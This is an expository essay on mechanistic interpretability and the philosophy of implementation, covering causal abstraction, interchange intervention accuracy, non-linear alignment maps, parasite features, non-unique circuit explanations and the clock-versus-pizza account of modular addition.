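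Suppose the algorithm adds three inputs, x, y and z, in two steps:

- S = x + y
- output = S + z

Two networks also return x + y + z for every input.

| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | x + y | z | sum of the two units |
| Network 2 | x | y + z | sum of the two units |

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 9 on the source, and using that value in the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. If we align S with the first unit of network 1, the swap sets that unit to 9, the second unit stays at 3, and the output is 12, as predicted. If we align S with the first unit of network 2, the swap sets that unit to 4, the second unit stays at 5, and the output is 9 rather than 12. The two networks compute the same function, but only network 1 implements this algorithm.

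Strictly, we also have to try network 2's second unit, and it passes with these inputs. Its value on the source is 11, so the network gives 1 + 11 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. This match is a coincidence that occurs whenever x − z is the same in the base and the source. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the algorithm still predicts 12, but the network gives 1 + 12 = 13.

Because a single test can mislead in this way, researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

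IIA = (number of tests in which N(b, s) = A(b, s)) / (number of tests)

N(b, s) and A(b, s) are the outputs of the network and the algorithm on base b after a swap from source s. If we draw all the inputs at random from the digits 0 to 9, network 1 has an IIA of 100 per cent. Network 2 has an IIA of 10 per cent when we align S with its first unit and about 7 per cent when we align S with its second.

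No method can recover S from network 2's hidden layer. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both set the layer's units to 1 and 5, but S is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second.

### Variables spread over several units

Trained networks often spread a variable over many units. Network 3 is a version of network 1 that mixes S and z:

- p = 0.6S + 0.8z
- q = 0.6z − 0.8S
- output = 1.4p − 0.2q

Neither unit passes the test. With the same base and source, swapping p gives an output of 14.4 and swapping q gives 6.6. But 0.6p − 0.8q always equals S, and 0.8p + 0.6q always equals z. A researcher can convert the activations into these two quantities, change the first to 9, leave the second at 3, and convert back, which gives p = 7.8 and q = −5.4. The output is then 12.

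The function that translates activations in this way is an alignment map. In network 3 it is a rotation, which describes the same points using rotated axes. Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so researchers use distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes as a gradient-based search over linear subspaces. DAS adjusts the rotation until swaps in the new coordinates make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Sun and Toneva note that several alignment maps can connect the same pair of models, so the search may have more than one solution.

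Geiger and collaborators tried this in 2024 on a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. In the proposed algorithm, B₁ records whether the first pair match, B₂ records whether the second pair match, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The team could not find groups of units that served as B₁ and B₂, but they found a suitable rotation.

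### Implementation after translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard build a general account of implementation on this practice. They call any reversible re-description of a system's variables a translation. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. They do not specify which translations are permitted.

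Their account keeps Chalmers's requirement that the match also hold under conditions that did not occur, but drops his requirement that each component of a computation have its own physical region. S and z can therefore share both units of network 3. Under Chalmers's stricter rule, the network trained on pairs of objects would apparently not implement the three-comparison algorithm.

Another circuit for the same task tests how far this relaxation should go. It has two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first two inputs match, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit compares only the third and fourth inputs. But D₁ and D₂ agree exactly when those two inputs match, so we can translate the circuit into one that contains B₂. Intervening on the translated circuit is awkward, because setting B₁ to "same" requires fixing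 D₁ at 1 and giving D₂ a new rule that compares only the third and fourth inputs. If we permit this translation, the circuit implements the three-comparison algorithm.

In their account, representation comes after implementation. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and they assign contents to the intermediate states by causal role. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. B₂ meets all three conditions for the property of matching in the second pair, and the units aligned with B₂ inherit its content. Unlike in Shagrir's account, content therefore does not select the algorithm.

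The third condition causes a difficulty. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives a wrong answer. The three-comparison algorithm fits this network almost perfectly, but an algorithm with a built-in exception for that pair fits it exactly. If we attribute the second algorithm to the network, none of its states is mistaken. We can speak of misrepresentation only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its poorer fit. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer it because the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or because simpler algorithms may predict better.

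### Any algorithm for the task

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits alignment maps to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without such a limit. They proved that a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Strings of text are countable.
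2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map by re-describing the hidden states so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. This is possible because countably many inputs produce only countably many hidden states, while there are uncountably many real numbers. Any coordinate can then serve as any variable of the algorithm. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, and the map can pair this combination with any unused hidden state. The proof chooses one from which the later layers give the output that the algorithm predicts, so the map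 in effect already contains the algorithm's answers.

The fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms for the task that the network already performs. This makes the result weaker than Searle's claim about his wall, since a network that adds three numbers does not thereby implement a word processor. But interpretability researchers want to tell apart algorithms for the same task. Networks 1 and 2 fall outside the theorem only because their hidden layers merge different inputs, which violates the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely satisfy that assumption before training, if their activations are exact real numbers.

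A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so the team also tried to learn such maps. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, trained the same way DAS trains a rotation. On the task with two pairs, non-linear maps gave close to perfect IIA in every layer of a small trained network. Linear maps (here, rotations) gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier layers, from which a researcher might have concluded that the network had finished its comparisons by then. The most complex non-linear map also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

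The results for language models were more extreme. The team used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that to pick the name. The team tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million or more learned the task. Non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and IIA was 100 per cent for models with random weights.

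The way a swap works explains these scores. Each swap passes through the map and back, and a sufficiently flexible map can learn to return a hidden state that happens to produce the right name, even in a model that never produces it unaided. The IIA then measures what the map has learned as well as what the network does. The theorem does not explain the scores, because an untrained model violates its fifth assumption.

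Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow every map, a perfect score is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses. Researchers also have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Minimal implementation and good explanation

Geiger and colleagues discuss the theorem as a new triviality argument, stronger than Putnam's, and largely accept it. They are inclined to count any translation at all as enough for implementation. They draw on a theory on which a causal explanation identifies what one could change to alter an outcome. Even a contrived translation offers this kind of control, at least in principle, and lets a researcher change one of the algorithm's variables while leaving the others alone. They also suggest reading the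 proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of whichever algorithm one likes.

However, they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. Researchers see only a sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what it will do after further training. An algorithm helps with this only if the network handles new inputs by the same steps. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that locating variables with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. For example, if the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, variants might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

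The experiments on language models give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low, so the map had not captured a general variable for word order. They also found that linear maps reached high IIA only once the 410-million-parameter model had learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map had almost perfect IIA throughout training. Their intuition is that this favours linear maps, but they say they cannot justify it formally.

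Geiger and colleagues also write that the 2025 team found the required maps strikingly difficult to identify, and could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. This is true of only one of the three algorithms tested on pairs of objects. That algorithm copies the first object into a variable, and its IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. For the other two algorithms, and for the names, the team learned maps that worked on test data of the same kind as the training data. The difficulty of finding contrived maps is therefore a weaker safeguard than Geiger and colleagues imply, and ruling such maps out depends mostly on testing whether they generalise to new kinds of input.

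Moving the restriction from implementation to explanation also affects individuation. If every sufficiently large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, we cannot use implementation to distinguish one such network from another. In his master argument, Shagrir similarly starts with a system that implements several automata, and he uses content to select one. Geiger and colleagues instead use the purposes of the people who want an explanation. They mention Shagrir's approach as a possible way to narrow down the mappings, but say it would need more than facts about manipulation and control.

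### What a restriction on the maps decides

Most researchers who use causal abstraction restrict the maps, and their choice of restriction can change which algorithm a network counts as implementing. Network 4 is network 2 with a third hidden unit, which holds z and has no connection to the output. The output is still the sum of the first two units. The hidden state is (1, 5, 3) on the base input and (4, 11, 6) on the source input.

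The idle unit makes S recoverable, because S equals the first unit plus the second minus the third. On the source this is 4 + 11 − 6 = 9. An invertible linear map can put that 9 into the base run while keeping the first unit at 1 and the third at 3. The second unit then becomes 11, and the output is 12. The same map gives the right answer for every base and source. A rotation does worse because it has to preserve lengths and angles. Swapping along the direction that corresponds to S produces only two-thirds of the required change, so the output is 10 instead of 12.

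The table shows which networks implement the algorithm that calculates x + y first.

| Permitted maps | Network 1 (x + y; z) | Network 2 (x; y + z) | Network 3 (mixed units) | Network 4 (idle unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units as they are | yes | no | no | no |
| Rotations | yes | no | yes | no |
| Invertible linear maps | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Any reversible map | yes | no | yes | yes |

The rows differ only in the rule for which physical differences count as differences in computational state, since networks 3 and 4 stay the same throughout. A researcher who permits only rotations and one who permits every linear map can therefore agree on all the weights and activations of network 4 but disagree about its algorithm, because they answer the taxonomic question differently. Putnam's unrestricted grouping of the rock's states raised the same question.

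One reason to prefer linear maps is that a unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can pick up a linearly encoded variable in one step. Geiger and colleagues describe linear decodability as a decent heuristic for whether some later part of a system can easily read the information. On this reasoning, a state counts as computational only if the rest of the network can readily use it. Coelho Mollo similarly groups physical states by how the device responds to them. Both approaches are narrow forms of individuation, because they appeal only to the system's internal properties.

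Linearity is only a rough guide to what a network uses, though. If network 4's idle unit held 10z instead of z, the swap by rotation would give 11.97, which rounds to 12. The rotation would then pass every test on digits once we rounded the outputs, so rescaling a value that the network doesn't use would change the verdict. A linear restriction may also exclude states that a network does use. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks encoded a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a pretrained large language model where a non-linear representation realised a causal variable, but Sutter and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that suggest language models encode some information non-linearly.

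### Parasite features

Network 4's idle unit closely resembles a thought experiment in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). In it, a language model gains a neurone that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can combine the neurone and this direction, so that swapping in a feminine subject makes the verb plural. The model then appears to implement a rule that English doesn't have and that the model never follows.

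They call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs by some property with another that steers the output, although the model does not use the first to control the second. They proved that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions if they are not parallel and the inputs form sufficiently tight, well-separated clusters. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do it too. Restricting causal abstraction to linear maps therefore avoids the full triviality shown by the 2025 theorem but still admits some spurious algorithms.

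Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, each consisting of a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found a map that made the subject's gender control the verb's number. They also looked for a more plausible variable in Llama-3.1-8B, the "carry" in two-digit addition. If the base is 27 + 64, which requires a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, a successful swap changes the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations. With the new maps, they found a candidate that passed the swap test, but the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The same carry information could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a carry should not do.

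The team then removed the two coordinates from the model. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12 per cent on average. So the model hardly needs these coordinates to add, although swapping their values controls its answer. The team acknowledges that the test is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

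This continues an older dispute. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described interventions that work partly through directions that have no effect on later layers, and called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable need not be perpendicular to such directions. Network 1 supports their reply. Raising its first unit by 1 and lowering its second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so that direction has no effect on later stages. Any change to the first unit alone lies partly along this direction, but the unit is still x + y. Sutter and colleagues therefore ask instead whether the two directions are causally independent in the model's normal operation. They concede that this is hard to define for a deep network and offer only conditions that should generally be sufficient for independence.

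Their criterion implies that network 4 does not calculate x + y first, even though a linear map achieves an IIA of 100 per cent. Geiger and colleagues could say that the network implements the algorithm in their minimal sense but the algorithm explains its behaviour badly. The circuit with D₁ and D₂ is similar, because its output copies D₂ regardless of D₁.

Finding a parasite does not show that the hypothesised variable is absent, because Llama may still represent the carry non-linearly. To find a non-linear representation, researchers would need a more flexible map, but they could also find more parasites with it.

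## Whether an interpretation is unique, and when two networks share one

Sutter and colleagues found rival algorithms for the same network by allowing very flexible maps. Rivals also appear under much stricter rules, even in networks with fewer than ten units. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They call this uniqueness identifiability, after the statistical term for a model whose parameters can be uniquely determined from data.

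### Counting every explanation

The team trained multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) on logic functions. Their main example, which computes XOR, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It is small enough that they could list candidate explanations and test them exhaustively, which nobody can do for a language model.

They searched in two orders. In the circuit-first search, they checked whether each possible sub-network still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. For each unit in a successful circuit, they then chose a threshold, counted activations above it as 1, and looked for a logic gate that fitted the result. An interpretation passed if every unit's gate, applied to the values of the units feeding it, gave that unit's value. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, and not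 both", and looked for units that carried its intermediate values. An interpretation passed this search only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was perfect.

| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Several circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Several interpretations of one circuit | 535.8 on average, 45,543 in total |
| Several algorithms with perfect IIA | both of the two formulas tested; in another XOR network, 4 of 56 |
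| Several places for one algorithm | 159 mappings for the two formulas together |

These counts are conservative in some respects, because the circuit-first search left out interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 and those that spread one gate over several units.

When the team increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that reproduced those layers' output.

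### What the counts are counts of

Only some of these rival explanations are cases of the indeterminacy that philosophers found in logic gates. The clearest evidence is a circuit from the second XOR network, for which Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations with their thresholds. One unit in its first hidden layer has three levels of activation.

| Inputs | Activation | 1 if above −0.003 | 1 if above 0.321 |
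|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | highest | 1 | 1 |
| one of each | middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 |

With the lower threshold the unit computes NAND, and with the higher one it computes NOR, which is true only when both inputs are false. This is grouping indeterminacy, as in Shagrir's three-range gate, but here it arose through training. The other unit in that layer also has three levels. In all 24 interpretations, one of the two units computes NAND and the other NOR, because two NANDs or two NORs would not carry enough information for XOR.

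Grouping doesn't account for all 24, however. The thresholds in the list form only six different combinations, and each appears with four sets of gates. The extra sets exist because some pairs of values never occur. If NOR is true, both inputs are 0, so NAND is true as well, and the next layer never receives NAND = 0 together with NOR = 1. A unit in that layer therefore fits both "OR of the two values" and "copy of the NAND value", which differ only for the missing pair. A researcher could produce that pair by patching the NAND unit from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 0, 0. The extra sets therefore remain only because the test uses ordinary runs. Chalmers closed this gap by requiring an implementation to be right about transitions that never happen.

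Interventions don't rule out every rival interpretation. Of the four formulas with perfect IIA in the same network, one combines "not both" with "at least one", while another negates "both or neither". They use the same units, but the unit that carries "not both" under one formula carries "both" under the other. This is interpretative indeterminacy, because swapping 0 and 1 on the intermediate values turns one formula into the other. The remaining two formulas are related in the same way. If we ignore labels, the four formulas reduce to two, one of which includes a redundant second check of "A or B".

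Having many possible circuits and locations is a different problem. The first formula fits whether we locate "at least one" in one hidden unit or another, and its steps are the same either way. Zero circuit error establishes that a sub-network can compute XOR alone, not that the whole network relies on it. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect. A network with redundant parts has many sufficient circuits, so finding many does not settle whether there is any doubt about what the network computes.

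### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. They allow that one could accept any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or helps people control it. They cite Wu and colleagues, who answered the charge of illusion partly by arguing that the disputed explanations still met those practical aims.

They consider several remedies for researchers who want a unique explanation. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one circuit in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They are more hopeful about applying causal abstraction in full, which would require an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. This would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but it would help less with the three-level units,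 because both thresholds can be right about everything the unit does. They also recommend checking explanations against many criteria at once, and they acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

They acknowledge that toy networks may be unrepresentative, and three later studies looked at pretrained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the groups of neurons that someone might report as responsible for an answer, in three families of models. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests that uniqueness is a matter of degree in real models.

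The other two reach contrasting results about whether the alternatives are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changed the statistics of the inputs to Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters while keeping the task fixed, and found circuits with different structures that could stand in for one another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The two studies varied different things, so both results may be right. Interchangeable circuits may be variants of one mechanism, but if the circuits aren't interchangeable, a researcher's choice of method can change which computation she reports.

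### Comparing networks without interpreting them

If one network has many interpretations, it is unclear what it means for two networks to share one. Sun and Toneva respond by comparing all the networks that each interpretation fits, which they call its implementations. They count two interpretations as equivalent if both have the same implementations.

The definition treats interpretations as equivalent if they differ only in their labels, provided the permitted maps include relabelling, but not if they group states differently. If high voltages count as 1, Shagrir's gate implements both AND and OR. These two interpretations are not equivalent, because an ordinary two-level AND gate implements only one of them. The two XOR formulas that differ only in their labels are equivalent when relabelling is permitted, because any network that fits one also fits the other.

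Whether two networks share an interpretation also depends on which maps are permitted and how detailed the interpretation is. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and only one map is permitted, the interpretation has a single implementation, and networks that differ in any weight are not equivalent. At the other extreme, if the interpretation gives only the overall function and every map is permitted, all networks that compute the function are equivalent. Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and argue that a definition without one has pathological results.

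Nobody can list all the implementations, so they estimate equivalence from a sample. They create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. They then measure how far apart two networks' activations are by how well a linear transformation converts each set into the other. If two networks share an interpretation, a network should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. The score, which they call congruity, is

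congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s counts the comparisons, two per round, in which a network was at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. For two equivalent networks this should happen about half the time, so that s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

They calibrated the score on the 600 networks that detect permutations, because they knew in advance which procedure each one used. Pairs built from the same procedure scored high, pairs that used different versions of sorting averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. The test treats the four sorting procedures as different interpretations, but the intermediate scores reflect what they have in common. Whether there are two algorithms or six depends on how much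 detail we include in the definition of "sort".

Their next test used language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, as in Sutter and colleagues' sentences about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found one circuit across the Pythia models and a different one in the GPT-2 models. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This supports Sun and Toneva's intended use, interpreting a small model and applying the result to a larger one. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only suggest why.

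They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next word. Congruity was 0.48 over all predicted tokens. It was significantly higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

The method still faces the problem of non-unique circuits. For the language models, the researchers need a circuit before they can decide which components to alter, and a different circuit would leave different components free to alter. The variants also stay close to the original network, so they sample only a small part of a family that may include networks with very different weights. A linear comparison would also fail to match two networks that follow the same steps but encode the intermediate values in nonlinearly related ways. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between activations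 constrains the distance between interpretations, but their upper bound becomes loose when an interpretation has widely varying implementations.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have argued for years about whether networks that add numbers modulo n share an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues (2023) described how a small transformer performed this addition, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks often use a second method.

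Both methods place each number on a circle. With p numbers, a has the position

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

and k, a whole number, is the circle's frequency. On an ordinary clock face, p is 12 and k is 1, so each number is 30° from the next.

The clock method adds the two angles. For 10 and 3 these are 300° and 90°, which make 390°, or 30° after a full turn, and 30° is the position of 1. A network has no protractor, so it has to use trigonometric identities:

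- cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
- sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

These require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer can do this with attention, which weights information from different positions in the input. The network gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

The pizza method avoids multiplication by averaging the two positions, which gives the midpoint between them:

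½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half the sum. For 10 and 3 the half-sum is 195°. The factor in front is cos 105°, about −0.26, and because it is negative the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 15°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on this line, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, since twice 15° and twice 195° are both 30° on the clock face. Networks can double an angle approximately by taking absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final score is

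|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Zhong and colleagues worked with 59 numbers, which have no exact opposites, but near-opposites still received weak scores. Their networks made up for this by using several circles with different frequencies.

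They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between the inputs. The result was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks changed from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and some may have used both.

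Zhong and colleagues individuate the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores rather than by the circuit that produces it. They ran every input to verify that the network doubled the angle, but did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses that question by describing the relevant layer as computing a numerical integral. Two networks could double the angle in different ways and both be pizzas by Zhong and colleagues' 2023 standard.

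### Two arguments for a single algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. It models this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets have only one number in common.

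In the networks, each frequency works like a remainder. A unit responds most strongly to certain numbers and more weakly to numbers a few steps away on its circle, so it narrows the answer only approximately. The correct answer is the number that fits best across all the frequencies. The team proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones by a reasonable margin. The number of frequencies that trained networks used also grew roughly logarithmically. In networks with one to four layers, the team could often replace units with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy.

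They compare this with breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a graph that programmers can write with different data structures. They accept that pizza and clock circuits may be very different at a lower level. They use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, while earlier researchers used it for what happens within one frequency. So their claim that there is one algorithm does not contradict the earlier claim that there are two.

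The unification results partly from broad definitions. In their proof, McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every unit with a sinusoidal response satisfies their main theorem about approximate sets. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the units are sinusoidal. Their template also specifies a logarithmic number of frequencies, but one-hidden-layer networks without learned input vectors use every available frequency, which is 29 frequencies for 59 numbers.

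Later in 2025 an overlapping team made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock, though possible in theory, does not arise in ordinary training. They studied all the first-layer units of one frequency together. Each unit adds a wave that depends on a to a wave that depends on b. If both waves have the same shift φ, then, writing θ for a number's angle on the circle,

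cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

Whatever the shift, the unit depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the pizza's midpoint. If the two shifts are unrelated, the units together carry all four quantities separately, and the possible states form a torus, the surface of a ring. The clock's cos(θₐ + θ_b) needs products, so neither case yields it.

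The team then examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation among these units, and the states formed a disc, as the pizza method predicts. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the shifts had nearly the same distribution with learned attention as with constant attention. In a network that received the two input vectors side by side instead of added together, the states formed a torus.

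If this is right, the disagreement was largely factual, and Zhong and colleagues misdescribed one of their networks. But the evidence mainly concerns the first layer. The 2023 measurements of the scores still show a difference between the networks, which could come from how the later weights use the same disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are also lenient about what counts as the same. They include the torus networks in their universal account because a disc is a projection of a torus, but a projection loses information. On a 12-hour face, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both fall at the centre of the disc but at different points on the torus.

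### How the grain changes the verdict

Suppose three idealised networks add correctly and use the same set of frequencies. At an early stage, one has the clock's circle, one the pizza's disc and one the torus. We can compare them by four standards without changing any of their weights.

| Two networks are the same if they share | Clock and pizza | Pizza and torus |
|---|---|---|
| the function from inputs to answers | same | same |
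| the strategy of combining clues from several frequencies | same | same |
| an early state that a linear map can derive from the other's, in at least one direction | different | same |
| early states that linear maps can convert in both directions | different | different |

McCracken and colleagues apply something like the second standard, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' treatment of the torus fits the third. Like the standard in the last row, Sun and Toneva's distance measure uses linear maps in both directions, but it applies to all of a network's activations and gives a degree of similarity. A finer standard would separate pizza algorithms that double the angle in different ways.

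The same choice arises within a single network. If we use three levels to describe the first-layer units in the 24-interpretation XOR circuit, as Coelho Mollo would, we don't have to choose between NAND and NOR.

Different grains are useful for different purposes. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a network's circles, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The description in terms of combined clues is too coarse to predict those errors, because it does not distinguish the two networks. But it is enough to estimate roughly how many frequencies a network will need for a much larger set of numbers, which doesn't require knowing how each circle works.

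## Whether a circuit account fixes the computation or only the mechanism

Suppose several researchers agree on a circuit and on how finely to describe it. They may still disagree about what the network computes, and the philosophers' examples suggest an argument that the circuit alone cannot settle this:

1. A circuit account describes a network's components, the causal relations between them, and how their activations behave, including under intervention.
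2. Two systems can be alike in all these respects and still perform different computations.
3. Whatever fixes which computation a system performs must differ between systems that perform different computations.
4. So a circuit account alone does not fix which computation a network performs.

The third premise only defines what it means to fix something. The second relies on cases such as Fresco, Artiga and Wolf's imaginary plankton, whose visual system they say computes AND in one environment and OR in another. One genuine case is enough, because the conclusion is about circuit accounts in general and allows exceptions such as a NOT gate, which computes NOT even if we swap its labels. More ablations and patches would not help, because they would only show more similarities between the two systems.

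### Denying that identical circuits can compute different things

Dewhurst would reject the second premise, because he regards AND and OR as interpretations of what a gate computes. Ma and Kanai defend a related view with an analogy. A triangle keeps its angles and side ratios when we swap the x and y axes, and they think a system likewise keeps its computational organisation when we relabel its states.

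This answers the argument when two systems differ only in their labels. But the two groups of plankton differ in where their food is, and nobody stipulated that difference. Ma and Kanai distinguish a system's causal relations to natural kinds in its environment from an interpreter's stipulations, and object only to the stipulations. Someone could therefore accept both their whole argument and the second premise.

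Rejecting the premise also creates a problem for interpretability, where researchers report that networks add numbers or compare names. If Dewhurst is right, the invented network computes only an operation on activations, and saying that it adds modulo 4 goes beyond what it computes. The circuit then fixes the computation, but most researchers want to find out more than that.

### Adding the task to the account

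One could instead reject the first premise, since researchers publish more than a causal diagram. The 2026 paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so the premise is partly a stipulation about what a circuit account is. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include the task a circuit performs in their definition of it, and Sun and Toneva count assigning meanings to components as part of interpretability.

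A circuit claim also depends on a set of inputs and a standard of success. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) investigates which attention heads language models such as GPT-2 small use to complete sentences with the right name. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. The paper tests all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. A subset qualifies only if interchange interventions on it succeed in more than a chosen share of the tests. With other prompts or another threshold, a different subset might qualify.

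If the task is part of the account, the two copies of the small network have different accounts, because one checks pairs and the other measures gaps. Williams and colleagues give a principled reason for including behaviour, arguing that we understand a part's role only by finding out what it contributes to the behaviour of a larger whole. They therefore reject a sharp contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research.

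However, the two copies also behave alike if we describe their behaviour in numbers. They differ only if we describe it as checking or measuring, and a researcher can get that description wrong. If a network multiplies modulo 5, something other than the researcher's description makes that true, such as the network's training, its use or what its states represent. Anyone who adds the task to the account therefore accepts that the causal part is not enough, and still has to say which facts make one statement of the task correct.

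### Settling for a class of computations

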